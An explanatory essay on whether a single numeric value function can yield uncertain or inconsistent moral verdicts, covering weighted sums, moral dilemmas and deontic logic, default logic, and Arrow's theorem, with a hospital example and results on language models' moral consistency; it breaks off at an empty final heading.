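# Whether one value function can give uncertain or inconsistent moral verdicts when its criteria conflict

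## What a value function is, and what makes a verdict uncertain or inconsistent

A value function is a rule that gives every option in a choice one real number, with higher numbers meaning morally better. Government analysts use rules of this kind to compare policies, and some researchers in machine ethics use them to get software to act acceptably. The technique attracts suspicion because the things that matter morally often conflict. For example, the plan that does the most good may treat people unequally, or go ahead without asking them. A moral evaluator (a person, a committee or a program) has to combine several judgements into one, and the result might be uncertain or inconsistent. The rule itself introduces neither problem, and this can be proved in a few lines. The problems come from the inputs to the rule and from how people use its output.

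### Scores, weights and totals

A consideration is a morally relevant factor on which an evaluator compares options, such as benefit, fairness or consent. Value pluralists hold that there are several considerations because morality contains several basic values that do not reduce to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) surveys their case. But options can compete even if only one value matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives an example in which pleasure is all that counts, but Jenny can take only one guest to a party, so Joe's pleasure competes with Jack's.

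A score is the number an option receives on one consideration. A weight is the number that says how much one point of score on that consideration counts towards the total. The usual way to put them together is to multiply and add:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + …

Here each v is a score and each w is its weight. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) uses this form, typically with scores from 0 to 100 and weights that add up to 1. The guide calls such methods compensatory, because a good score on one consideration can make up for a poor score on another. It also warns that the zero point is arbitrary, so totals can be compared by their differences but not by their ratios. For example, an option with a total of 80 is not twice as good as one with a total of 40.

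The menu is the set of options available in a given choice. A verdict is the evaluator's judgment that an option is best, permitted, required or forbidden.

Suppose, then, that a hospital must adopt one of three plans, and that its ethics committee has scored each from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Benefit | Fairness | Consent | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 1 | 15 |
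| C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 |

If every criterion has a weight of 1, plan C wins by one point over A and two over B. It does the least good of the three plans and wins largely because of its score on consent. Using equal weights still means assuming that a point of consent is worth exactly as much as a point of benefit, and the hospital would have to defend that assumption like any other.

Without the totals, the scores don't rank the plans, because no plan is at least as good as another on every criterion. Plan A beats B on benefit and consent but loses on fairness; B beats C on benefit and fairness but loses on consent; and C beats A on fairness and consent but loses on benefit. The ranking exists only because the committee decided to add the scores and chose those weights.

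### Evaluating, classifying and choosing

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) separates three steps that people often conflate. In moral evaluation, the agent identifies the morally relevant factors and gives each option some moral standing, so that the options can be compared. In moral assessment, it sorts the options into categories such as permissible, impermissible and obligatory. In moral decision, it picks one of the permissible options and carries it out. The paper's formal model has a separate function for each step. A permissibility function takes the result of the evaluation and returns a subset of the available options, and a decision function then selects from that subset.

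Baum and Slavkovik's worked example is a content moderation program that must decide whether to censor a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph, a famous war picture of a naked child. If censoring the post scores 3 "moral points", leaving it up scores 4, and the rule permits any option with a positive value, then both options are permissible and leaving the post up is merely preferable. In another version of the case, they count favourable markers instead, and censoring gets one while leaving the post up gets two. A rule that requires two favourable markers permits only leaving the post up. A rule that excludes any option with an unfavourable marker may permit neither. The evaluation is the same under these last two rules, but the permitted options differ.

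The same is true of the hospital's totals. If only the best plan is permissible, C is required, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on weighing reasons understands a required option as the only permissible one. If any plan with a total of at least 16 is permissible, the hospital must not adopt B but may adopt either A or C, and neither is required. It could then choose A because A is cheaper. Baum and Slavkovik allow efficiency and similar concerns into this last step as long as they do not override the moral limits. So if an auditor finds that the hospital adopted A although its value function ranks C first, that alone does not show an inconsistency, because the rule that turns totals into verdicts may permit both plans.

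Their notion of evaluation is also broader than a value function. They allow evaluation to produce a list of values or a ranking with gaps, as long as the result is rich enough to sort the options. The claims about rankings below hold only when evaluation gives each option a single number.

### Why single numbers cannot rank in a circle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines two properties central to the logic of rankings. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever X equals or beats Y, X also equals or beats every option that Y equals or beats.

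Let v be a value function that assigns each plan a real number, and let X rank at least as high as Y exactly when v(X) ≥ v(Y). Every pair of plans is then ranked, because one of any two real numbers is always at least as large as the other. The ranking is also transitive, because if v(X) ≥ v(Y) and v(Y) ≥ v(Z), then v(X) ≥ v(Z). It can't place A above B, B above C and C above A, because that would require v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A), which would make v(A) larger than itself.

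The proof does not depend on where the numbers came from. However much the considerations conflict, once each option has a single number, the ranking has no cycles or gaps. The converse also holds for a finite set of options. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of course notes from Columbia University, states that a relation on a finite set has a numerical representation if and only if it is a complete preference relation (transitivity is part of the definition of "preference relation" here). An auditor can use this result. If an evaluator sincerely ranks three fixed options in a cycle, its verdicts do not come from a single value function over those options, even if it is documented as using one.

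Circular preferences can also cost a person money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences retells the story of a stamp collector who ranks three stamps in a circle and will pay 10 cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers. After three swaps, she has the stamp she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can begin again. The argument works only if she keeps paying for swaps however many she has already made, which a critic may doubt.

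Two plans can tie. If C had scored 2 on benefit instead of 3, it would have matched A at 16. A tie is still a completed comparison, because the evaluator can say without hesitation that the two plans are equally good. But even the smallest change to either total would break the tie.

This result does not show that the ranking is correct. A function that scored plans by alphabetical order would give a complete and transitive ranking, but the ranking would be useless as a moral guide. The result also applies only to a fixed function with fixed inputs, and most of the difficulties below arise because the function or its inputs change.

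### Conflicting reasons and contradictory verdicts

In the hospital's case, benefit favours A, fairness favours B and consent favours C. These reasons can conflict without contradiction, just as someone who promised to visit her mother but is tired has a reason to go and a reason to stay at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* calls a reason that favours an act a pro tanto reason, and distinguishes such reasons from what someone ought, must or may do all things considered.

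Two verdicts contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same set of options, on the same facts and by the same standard. "C is better than A" contradicts "A is better than C", and "A is permitted" contradicts "A is forbidden". If prudence forbids giving up a benefit so that a stranger can have a smaller one, and morality permits it, the two verdicts don't contradict each other, because they come from different functions, each of which may be consistent. An evaluator is uncertain, rather than inconsistent, when it has no settled verdict or holds one with less than full confidence.

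Choices that seem inconsistent can also turn out to be consistent once we know the reasons for them. Suppose a polite diner takes no apple when only one is left in the bowl, but takes one when there are two. She seems to prefer no apple to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. Her choices are consistent, however, if she dislikes taking the last of anything. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued more generally that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something beyond them, such as objectives, values or norms.

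### Where the trouble enters

A verdict is most often uncertain because some facts are unknown. The committee may have based C's benefit score of 3 on a forecast. If the true figure is 1, C totals 15 and A wins. Baum and Slavkovik call this descriptive uncertainty, meaning incomplete information about the world. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, the resulting gap in the ranking would be uniquely resolvable, meaning that a complete ranking already underlies the incomplete one and more knowledge or thought would reveal it.

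The committee could know every fact about the three plans and still disagree about how much consent should count. Doubling the weight on benefit changes the totals to 25 for A, 21 for B and 20 for C, which moves C from first place to last. Baum and Slavkovik call doubt about weights moral uncertainty, a term that also covers doubt about which features matter and how values should translate into permissions. Better reasoning could settle the disagreement only if there is a correct set of weights to find. If there is none, several ways of completing the ranking are equally open.

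There may be pairs of options that no weighting of criteria can rank correctly. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, and she is not obviously missing a fact or a number. Philosophers call two options incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Ruth Chang has proposed that some such pairs are still comparable, and she calls the relation between them parity. A value function cannot express either relation, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

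An option's score can also change when the option itself does not. Some scales set their endpoints by the best and worst options available, so adding or removing an option can rescale the others. Wording can have a similar effect, and the clearest evidence comes from language models used as moral evaluators. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four models on rewritten versions of everyday dilemmas. For 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under superficial changes to the text but flipped when the point of view changed. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that reversing the order of the options in *MoralChoice*, a set of test scenarios, flipped a model's verdict in 14.3% of high-ambiguity pairs before training on moral argument and in 6.6% after.

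The evidence is mixed. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five newer model families on paraphrases and found the same verdict on 90 to 100% of pairs. But it used only ten pairs, and a paraphrase is a milder change than a new narrator. One could also argue that a new narrator gives the model relevant information, such as a hint about who is likely to be leaving things out. Van Nuenen designed the rewrites to keep the underlying conflict constant, which weakens this argument but may not defeat it. The proof about real numbers holds either way. A program that maps texts to numbers cannot rank them in a circle, but it can give different numbers to two texts that describe the same case.

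Verdicts can also vary at random when the text stays the same, because language models usually draw their answers at random from a range of likely ones. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put healthcare vignettes to 19 model configurations ten times each. Depending on the question, the median configuration gave its own most common answer between 63% and 84% of the time. The answers were on five- or seven-point scales, so some of the differences may have been small. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), identical prompts sent again days or weeks later got the same answer between 85.6% and 98.8% of the time, depending on the model. Within any one run, the totals put the three plans in order, but that order can change between runs because C leads A by only one point. Someone who takes the comparison of A with B from one run, B with C from another and C with A from a third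 may therefore end up with a circle that no single run contained.

The last source is the rules that turn values into permissions. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that forbids any plan scoring below 4 on any consideration. Plan A fails on fairness, B on consent and C on benefit, so the rule forbids all three, even though the ranking is unchanged and C is still on top. This is close to what philosophers call a moral dilemma, in which an agent is required to do each of two things but cannot do both. When no option is permitted, Baum and Slavkovik allow the decision step to fall back on the least objectionable option, ask a human, or put off acting. They treat the choice of fallback as a moral matter in its own right, and the committee's totals do not settle it.

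## Checking whether the rules can all be obeyed

The hospital's minimum-score rule was an ordinary one, but it left the committee with no permitted plan. Someone who builds or audits an evaluator would want to find such problems before a real choice has to be made. Looking for conflicting rules isn't enough, because even sensible rules often conflict.

### Several duties at once

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross built a theory around such conflicts. He used the term "prima facie duty" for a feature of an act that would make the act a duty if nothing else about it mattered morally. His list, which he did not claim was complete, has duties of fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. An act usually falls under several of them. If I miss an appointment to help the victims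 of an accident, my act is prima facie wrong because it breaks a promise and prima facie right because it relieves distress. Ross compared this to a body under several forces, whose movement depends on all of them. He apologised for the term "prima facie", which suggests a first impression that may be false. He meant a real feature of the act, much like the pro tanto reasons of the previous section.

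These duties have no fixed order. Ross thought that the duty not to injure people is more stringent than the duty to benefit them, and that promises normally come before benevolence, but that a large benefit can outweigh a trivial promise. A small benefit is not enough, so he thought we should keep a promise that would produce 1,000 units of good for one person even if breaking it would produce 1,001 for someone else. A weighted sum can accommodate this by giving promise-keeping its own weight and scoring trivial promises lower than serious ones. But Ross denied that any principle takes us from the separate duties to the final answer. He compared the final judgement to judging how beautiful a poem is on the whole, which he thought nobody does by reasoning from its particular merits and defects. On his view, the hospital's weights could at best summarise judgements the committee had reached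 in some other way.

Ross was as sure of the general duties as of the axioms of mathematics, but much less sure about particular cases, where the best we can reach is a "considered opinion (it is never more)". Any act will probably help or harm many people in ways the agent knows nothing about, so we always take a moral risk. An evaluator based on Ross's theory would therefore often be uncertain.

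A theory with several duties would be consistent if, in each case, one duty were more pressing than the others. Ross assumed something like this. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, quotes a later book in which Ross wrote that requiring and forbidding the same action would "put an end to all ethical judgment". But McConnell observes that distinguishing prima facie duties from actual ones does not prove that dilemmas are impossible, since two duties might both remain binding after they are compared.

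### Consistent rules that collide

In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), the American philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a test for whether a set of rules is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* (2002), which quotes her definition, the rules are consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there, and inconsistent otherwise. Rules that pass this test can still conflict regularly in the actual world.

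For example, a criminal defence lawyer must keep her client's disclosures secret and must also tell the court if her client commits perjury. She cannot always do both, but the two rules are consistent because she could obey both if clients never lied under oath. The hospital's rule against any score below 4 is also consistent, because a plan that scored 5 on benefit, fairness and consent would satisfy it, even though the committee has no such plan.

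Rules fail the test when no change in the facts would make them compatible. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) quotes the English philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a man who thinks he ought never to take part in a blood sport and also thinks he ought to go foxhunting. Williams set such cases aside because he doubted they raise interesting questions of their own. He was concerned with conflicts where the facts, rather than logic, prevent someone from meeting two obligations.

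The test is quite weak. The rules "treat every patient who arrives" and "treat no patient who arrives" pass it together, because nobody can break either one in a world where no patient ever arrives. An auditor can fix this by considering only worlds in which the rules have something to apply to. Even then, the lawyer's two duties would pass, because they are compatible in some of those worlds, though they conflict when the client has just lied. The auditor therefore also has to check the rules against the menus that the evaluator will actually face.

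### One rule is enough

A builder might try to prevent conflicts between rules by ranking them, so that the higher rule always takes priority. Ross's remarks about promises count against any fixed order, since a serious promise can matter more than a mild harm and a serious harm can matter more than a trivial promise. Ranking also fails when a rule conflicts with itself, because a rule can't be ranked above itself.

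The best-known example is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A concentration camp guard tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live, and that both will die if she refuses. She has the same, equally strong reason to save each child. Greenspan (1983) attributes a simpler case to Marcus, in which a doctor has two patients who need him equally and can save only one.

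Suppose the doctor can save either Park or Quinn but not both, and his only rule is to save any patient he can. The rule requires him to save Park, because he can, and to save Quinn for the same reason. It still passes Marcus's test, because there is a possible world in which patients never need him at the same moment. The doctor doesn't lack information, either. Greenspan reads Marcus as denying that the doctor is merely uncertain about whom to save, because the patients' claims really are equal and the rule supports both.

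Someone who can't obey every rule doesn't necessarily do wrong. When a rescuer can save only one of two drowning people, few of us think she acts wrongly whichever she saves. Philosophers who deny that genuine moral dilemmas exist say her real duty is disjunctive, to save one or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dilemmas describes this as natural for the drowning pair, and also for someone who can afford to give to only one of several good charities. It is harder to accept for Sophie, who would feel enormous guilt whichever child she saved, and we would think less of her if she didn't.

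### Deriving a contradiction

So far the doctor has two duties that he cannot both perform, but this is not a contradiction. "The doctor is required to save Park" contradicts only "the doctor is not required to save Park", which we have not yet derived. To derive it, we need two principles from deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation and permission.

Let P stand for saving Park and Q for saving Quinn, and let O mean that the doctor is required, all things considered, to do what follows. McConnell's derivation has seven lines:

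1. O(P). The doctor is required to save Park.
2. O(Q). The doctor is required to save Quinn.
3. P and Q together are impossible.
4. If O(P) and O(Q), then O(P and Q). Requirements add up.
5. If O(P and Q), then P and Q together are possible. What is required must be possible.
6. O(P and Q), from lines 1, 2 and 4.
7. Not O(P and Q), from lines 3 and 5.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five must be false. Lines 1 to 3 describe the dilemma. Philosophers call the principle in line 4 agglomeration and the one in line 5 "ought implies can". Both principles are plausible. If I ought to post a letter and ought to buy milk, it seems I ought to do both. And it would be strange to require someone to do what nobody could do.

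A different derivation reaches a contradiction without agglomeration. Suppose that whatever a required act makes unavoidable is also required. If the doctor saves Quinn, he unavoidably fails to save Park. He is required to save Quinn, so he is required not to save Park. But he is also required to save Park, so saving Park is both required and forbidden. If we add that no act can be both, we have a contradiction.

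According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this argument is the better one for people who want to rule out dilemmas on purely conceptual grounds, even though most of the debate has been about agglomeration. The principle that no act is both required and forbidden is very hard to give up. It follows from two others, that what is required is permitted and that what is permitted is not forbidden. Defenders of dilemmas have usually rejected the principle about unavoidable results instead, and they have an independent reason to doubt it. I ought to help a man who has been robbed, and I can't do so unless someone has robbed him, but it hardly follows that someone ought to have robbed him.

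### Which premise to give up

Williams kept "ought implies can" and gave up agglomeration. In "Ethical Consistency" (1965), he argued that a person in such a conflict thinks that he ought to do each of the two things, but not that he ought to do both. This fits what he can do, since he can do each but not both. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen also rejected agglomeration.

Beirlaen objects that we need agglomeration elsewhere. If Mary has promised to meet one friend at the gym at 7pm and another at the airport at 10pm, she can surely conclude that she ought to meet both. In an example from the philosopher and logician John Horty, Smith's country requires him to fight in the army or perform alternative service, and as a pacifist he ought not to fight. We want to conclude that he ought to perform the service. The usual proof first combines his two obligations into one, which a logic without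 agglomeration doesn't allow.

Beirlaen therefore suggests combining requirements only when the agent can meet them together. Mary and Smith can then still draw their conclusions, but the doctor can't conclude that he must save both patients. Some versions of this rule would still require too much, however. Suppose Mary had promised to be at both the airport and the gym at 7pm. If she ought to be at the airport, then by a standard principle she also ought to do anything that logically follows from being there, such as "be at the airport or give away her car". She can do that and be at the gym, so the rule combines the two requirements. But she can't be at the airport while she is at the gym, so she can meet both requirements only by giving away her car. If whatever her requirements make unavoidable is also required, Mary must give away her car, and the same steps would show that she must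 do almost anything else she could do at the gym. Beirlaen's version avoids this result because it extends requirements only to what follows by logic alone, and Mary can't be in both places because of the distance between them. Anyone who programs the rule would have to distinguish logical consequences from those that depend on physical facts.

Other defenders of dilemmas, including E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg, took them as counterexamples to "ought implies can". A case outside the dilemma debate gives this some support. Someone who gambles away the money she owes can no longer repay it, but we would hardly say that her debt has lapsed. The doctor's case is different, though, because he did nothing to cause his inability. Marcus also held that dilemmas are real. She keeps the first three lines, so she must reject agglomeration or "ought implies can" to avoid the contradiction. Her consistency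 test doesn't remove the contradiction, because it applies to the rules, and the derivation is about the verdicts they give in one case.

McConnell keeps both principles and denies that there are genuine dilemmas. He sets aside cases that people bring on themselves, for example by making two promises they know they can't both keep. In the remaining cases, he says, either one duty overrides the other or the agent does not know which does. He has to explain why decent people feel bad whatever they do, and he says they feel regret. We can reasonably regret any loss of something good, even when we acted rightly. Remorse would be appropriate only if we had done wrong, so a critic who insists that the feeling is remorse is assuming the wrongdoing he needs to prove.

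McConnell also has a positive argument, based on why people ask for moral advice. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who depended on him. If the student were in a genuine dilemma, an adviser could truthfully tell him that he ought to do each, and he would rightly find that useless. He asks because he thinks there is one thing he ought to do. A defender of dilemmas can reply that the student doesn't know whether his dilemma is genuine, so it makes sense for him to ask. McConnell answers that if nobody can ever tell a genuine dilemma from an apparent one, nobody has grounds for believing in genuine ones. If people can sometimes tell, it would be irrational for them to keep seeking advice, but the student doesn't seem irrational.

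This argument works better for the student than for the doctor. The student's two duties are of different kinds, and a wise friend might notice something he has missed. The doctor already knows that the claims are equal and has nothing left to ask about. McConnell's side needs the disjunctive duty to save one patient or the other in order to deny that the doctor faces a dilemma.

Bohse (2005), in *A Paraconsistent Solution to the Problem of Moral Dilemmas*, keeps both the dilemmas and the deontic principles and accepts the contradiction that follows. In ordinary logic, a contradiction lets us prove anything, so an evaluator that accepted lines 6 and 7 could derive any verdict. Bohse therefore proposes a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not let us prove everything. An evaluator using this logic could accept both lines without being able to derive every verdict, but the doctor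 would still have to choose between Park and Quinn.

### Treating rules as defaults

In "Reasoning with Moral Conflicts" (2003), Horty approached the problem through default logic, which computer scientists developed for rules with exceptions. A default is a rule that we apply unless something defeats it. In the usual example, "birds fly", we conclude that a bird flies but withdraw the conclusion if we learn that it is a penguin. If moral rules are defaults, an evaluator can start from the facts and apply as many rules as it can without contradicting itself. The result is one coherent set of duties.

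Often there is only one such set. For example, if a promise to meet a friend for lunch conflicts with the duty to help an accident victim, and the duty has higher priority, it defeats the promise. But the doctor's rule can support two sets, one in which he saves Park and therefore not Quinn, and another in which he saves Quinn and not Park. Both sets are coherent, and the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other.

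On a permissive reading, the doctor ought to do anything that appears in at least one coherent set. He ought to save Park, and he ought to save Quinn, but it is not true that he ought to save both, because no coherent set includes saving both. This is close to Williams's position. Its drawback is that the doctor also ought not to save Park, since not saving Park appears in the set where he saves Quinn. On a cautious reading, he ought to do only what follows from every coherent set. He has a disjunctive duty to save one of the two, but no duty to save Park in particular, so lines 1 and 2 of the derivation are false on this reading. Both readings give the same result for Smith, because his obligations are compatible and support only one set, which includes performing alternative service.

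An evaluator meant to guide action should probably use the cautious reading, because the doctor can follow the instruction to save one patient. The permissive reading is useful for recording the claim he did not meet. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should feel some compunction and make it up to the other person. The cautious verdict alone would not show that either was due.

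### Why a maximiser always permits something

A maximiser permits an option if no available option has a higher value, and forbids it otherwise. If the number of options is finite, it always permits at least one. We can go through the options one by one, each time keeping the higher-valued of the current option and the next, or either if they tie. The last one kept is at least as good as all the others. In the hospital's case, we keep A (16) over B (15), then C (17) over A, so the maximiser permits C. If saving Park and saving Quinn have equal value, the doctor may do either.

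Brown's *Consequentialize This* (2011) uses this fact to settle a dispute about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. Defenders often answer objections by revising their account of what makes an outcome bad. If a critic complains that the view permits breaking promises, they say that a broken promise makes an outcome worse. Some philosophers suspected that every moral theory could be rewritten as a form of consequentialism in this way. Brown represents a theory as a function that takes any finite menu and returns the permitted options. He proves that the function maximises a single complete ranking exactly when it meets three conditions: it gives the same verdicts whoever is choosing, it always permits something, and if it ever permits x while forbidding y, it never permits y when x is available.

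A theory that allows moral dilemmas breaks the requirement that at least one option always be permitted. If a theory forbids every violation of a right, without exception, and every act available to someone violates one, the theory permits nothing. No ranking of finitely many options can reproduce that verdict, however bad it makes violations, because some option will still be at the top. Brown argues that gaps in the ranking would not change this, since an option counts as one of the best if nothing available is better. If the hospital could choose among infinitely many plans, worth 9, 9.9, 9.99 and so on, no plan would be best and a maximising theory would permit none. But that does not help a ranking reproduce dilemmas that arise with finitely many options.

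Some theories always permit at least one option but do not maximise. Brown's example is a rule that permits any option with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available. If the options are worth 120, 100 and 80, the cut-off is 96, so the rule permits 100 and forbids 80. If we replace the 120 with a 60, the cut-off falls to 80, and the rule permits both. A maximising rule that permitted 100 and forbade 80 in the first case would also forbid 80 in the second, because 100 is still available.

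An evaluator is therefore guaranteed to permit something only if it permits whatever ranks highest. The hospital's rule permitted only options that reached a minimum score, so it could forbid all of them. An auditor who finds a value function inside a program should still check whether the program can forbid everything.

A maximiser might try to allow for dilemmas by adding impossible options to the ranking. In the doctor's case, saving both patients is impossible but better than saving only one. If an act is right only when nothing in the enlarged ranking ranks above it, saving only Park and saving only Quinn are both wrong. Brown's proof still holds for menus that contain only options the agent can take. Adding impossible options also conflicts with "ought implies can" if we take the top option to be required.

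It is hard to decide which impossible options to include, because almost any choice looks bad beside something that nobody could do. A plan with A's benefit, B's fairness and C's consent would total 26, and if the committee added it to the ranking, all three real plans would be wrong. The committee could avoid this by including only impossible options that would meet all of its duties at once. But it would then need to know its duties before it drew up the ranking, so the ranking could not explain them.

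## Combining several considerations into one ranking

A maximiser always permits at least one option because it has a complete ranking. The hospital gets its ranking by adding each plan's scores for benefit, fairness and consent, which assumes something about how the three relate.

### What addition assumes

In a weighted sum, each consideration contributes its own amount, whatever the other scores are. The hospital's plain sum therefore gives the same total to a plan with 9 on benefit and 2 on fairness as to one with 6 on benefit and 5 on fairness, if their consent scores are equal. Whether that shared score is 1 or 9, it adds the same amount to both totals. So the trade-off rate between two considerations can't depend on the level of a third.

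Decision analysts call this condition mutual preferential independence. It holds if, whenever two options differ on only some considerations, changing the scores they share on the rest never changes how the two options rank. According to Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, under some technical assumptions, a ranking over three or more considerations has an additive value function if and only if it meets this condition. They cite the economist Gérard Debreu's work on independent factors, *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960), and Keeney and Raiffa's widely used textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The textbook's central question is how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed gain on another. If the condition holds, her answer doesn't depend on the scores on the other objectives.

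The condition applies to the ranking, not the formula that produces it. Bouyssou and Pirlot, in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, point out that a sum can be rewritten as a product without changing the order of the options. Conversely, multiplying positive scores gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. So an auditor who finds multiplication in a program has not yet shown that the program violates the condition.

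### When consent matters more

Consent is likely to violate the condition, because it matters more as treatment becomes more invasive. Suppose version X of a programme scores 7 on benefit and 2 on consent, and version Y scores 5 on benefit and 6 on consent. If staff only take patients' temperatures, the extra benefit may justify the weaker consent, so X is better. If they perform surgery, Y is better. No additive function can give both verdicts, whatever its weights. The two versions are equally invasive in each case, so invasiveness adds the same amount to both totals and can't change their order.

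The builder can repair the function with an interaction term, a term whose size depends on two scores together. Let b be benefit, c consent and i invasiveness, each from 0 to 10, with higher values of i meaning more invasive:

V = b − i + 0.1ic

| Version | Benefit | Consent | Total when i = 1 | Total when i = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7 | 2 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |

A point of consent is now worth 0.1 points of benefit for the temperature check and 0.9 for the surgery. The "− i" makes invasiveness count against a programme unless consent is complete, in which case invasiveness makes no difference. The term is easy to forget, because b + 0.1ic gives the same two verdicts, but without it a programme with any consent at all would score higher as it became more invasive.

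Another repair is to redefine the considerations. If we replace invasiveness and consent with a single consideration, intrusion without consent, measured as i(10 − c)/10, then V is benefit minus intrusion. This is the same function as before, but it is now additive. Whether a value function is additive therefore depends partly on how its builder divides up the considerations.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a redefinition is always available. Susan Hurley described a theory on which we should maximise total welfare, except when this would leave someone below a certain minimum, in which case equality counts for more. She took this to mean that facts other than the considerations can change their weights. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, reply that the theory probably has a further consideration, the number of people below the minimum.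 They suspect that whenever weights seem to shift, we haven't found the fundamental considerations yet, but admit they have not shown this in general. Adding considerations also has a drawback, since the new ones may overlap with the old. For example, nobody can change how many people are below the minimum without changing someone's welfare.

### Scores that do not add up

Even if the condition holds, the committee's scores may be the wrong ones to add. Smith and Dyer give an example of someone who values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a number for how much she can consume. Her ranking meets the condition because logarithms turn the product into a sum. If an analyst asks her which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, she will naturally say 0.6, but the correct halfway point for an additive function is about 0.45.

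If her consumption is fixed, she would accept a cut from 50 years to 12.5 in return for an increase in quality from 0.2 to 0.4, because quartering the years halves their square root and the increase doubles the quality. She would accept the same cut for an increase from 0.4 to 0.8. An additive function must count the two improvements as equal, because each makes up for the same loss of years, but her natural scores make the second twice as large as the first. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the same weight multiplies both improvements.

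Analysts often score each consideration separately, as the hospital's committee did when it rated benefit without mentioning fairness or consent. Smith and Dyer argue that this practice relies on extra assumptions about strength of preference, meaning how much bigger one improvement is than another. Some economists doubt that such comparisons mean anything, since they don't correspond to any choice a person could make. Mark Machina wrote that if he were asked to compare two improvements this way, he would ask what the question meant.

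### A majority of considerations

Suppose the committee decides that its numbers are too doubtful to add and keeps only the order of the plans on each consideration.

| Consideration | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | A | B | C |
| Fairness | B | C | A |
| Consent | C | A | B |

An obvious rule is to prefer whichever plan is better on more considerations. It ranks A above B, B above C and C above A, each by two considerations to one. This ranking is circular, even though each consideration alone ranks the plans consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the same pattern among three voters, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

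The committee could avoid the circle by comparing two plans and then comparing the winner with the third. But the order of the comparisons would then decide the result, so whoever sets the order could make any of the three plans win. If the committee starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B.

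The mathematician Kenneth May used this pattern in 1954 to explain why individuals' preferences were circular in experiments. He suggested that people prefer whichever option is better by more criteria. The pattern is not specific to morality. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, describes four designs that engineers might compare by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost, and majority comparisons across these criteria also produce a circle.

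### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority rule. He was interested in combining the rankings of different people, but we can state his conditions with considerations in place of voters:

1. The procedure gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
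3. If one plan is better than another on every consideration, it ranks higher overall.
4. No consideration is a "dictator", meaning that whichever of two plans is better on it always ranks higher overall.
5. How two plans compare overall depends only on how each consideration ranks those two, and not on where other plans come. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. A, B and C may still have a correct ranking, but the theorem rules out a general method of finding it that satisfies the conditions and uses only the order of the plans on each consideration.

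Familiar methods fail different conditions. Majority comparison fails the second, as the circle shows. Lexical priority, which would rank plans by benefit and use the other considerations only to break ties, makes benefit a dictator. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking and adds them up, fails the fifth condition. Suppose there is a fourth plan, so that first place earns four points and last place earns one. If the fourth plan is worst on every consideration, A, B and C tie at 9 points. If it comes just below C on every consideration instead, C keeps its 9 points but B falls to 8 and A to 7, although their order relative to one another is the same on every consideration as before.

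Allowing gaps in the ranking does not help much. *Aggregating Moral Preferences* (Adler 2016) examines how to combine the moral rankings of several idealised advisers. If the overall ranking may have gaps and the procedure treats the advisers alike, only a unanimity rule satisfies conditions like Arrow's. This rule ranks one option at least as high as another only when every adviser does. The same rule for considerations would leave the three hospital plans unranked, as they were without their totals.

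Hurley objected to applying the first condition to moral considerations. A voter can change her mind about plan A, but if A becomes less fair, then A itself has changed. On this view, there is no reason to ask what the procedure would do if the same plans ranked differently on fairness. Hedden and Nebel answer that this may be true of options described in every detail, but not of a public policy, which could turn out more or less fair than expected. We may also want a procedure that works before we know the scores. This applies to the hospital, because the committee will probably use its method again. Hedden and Nebel add that even if the facts about the options are fixed, similar impossibility results hold when the options are varied enough and the procedure depends only on how they do on each consideration.

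### Scores with a common unit

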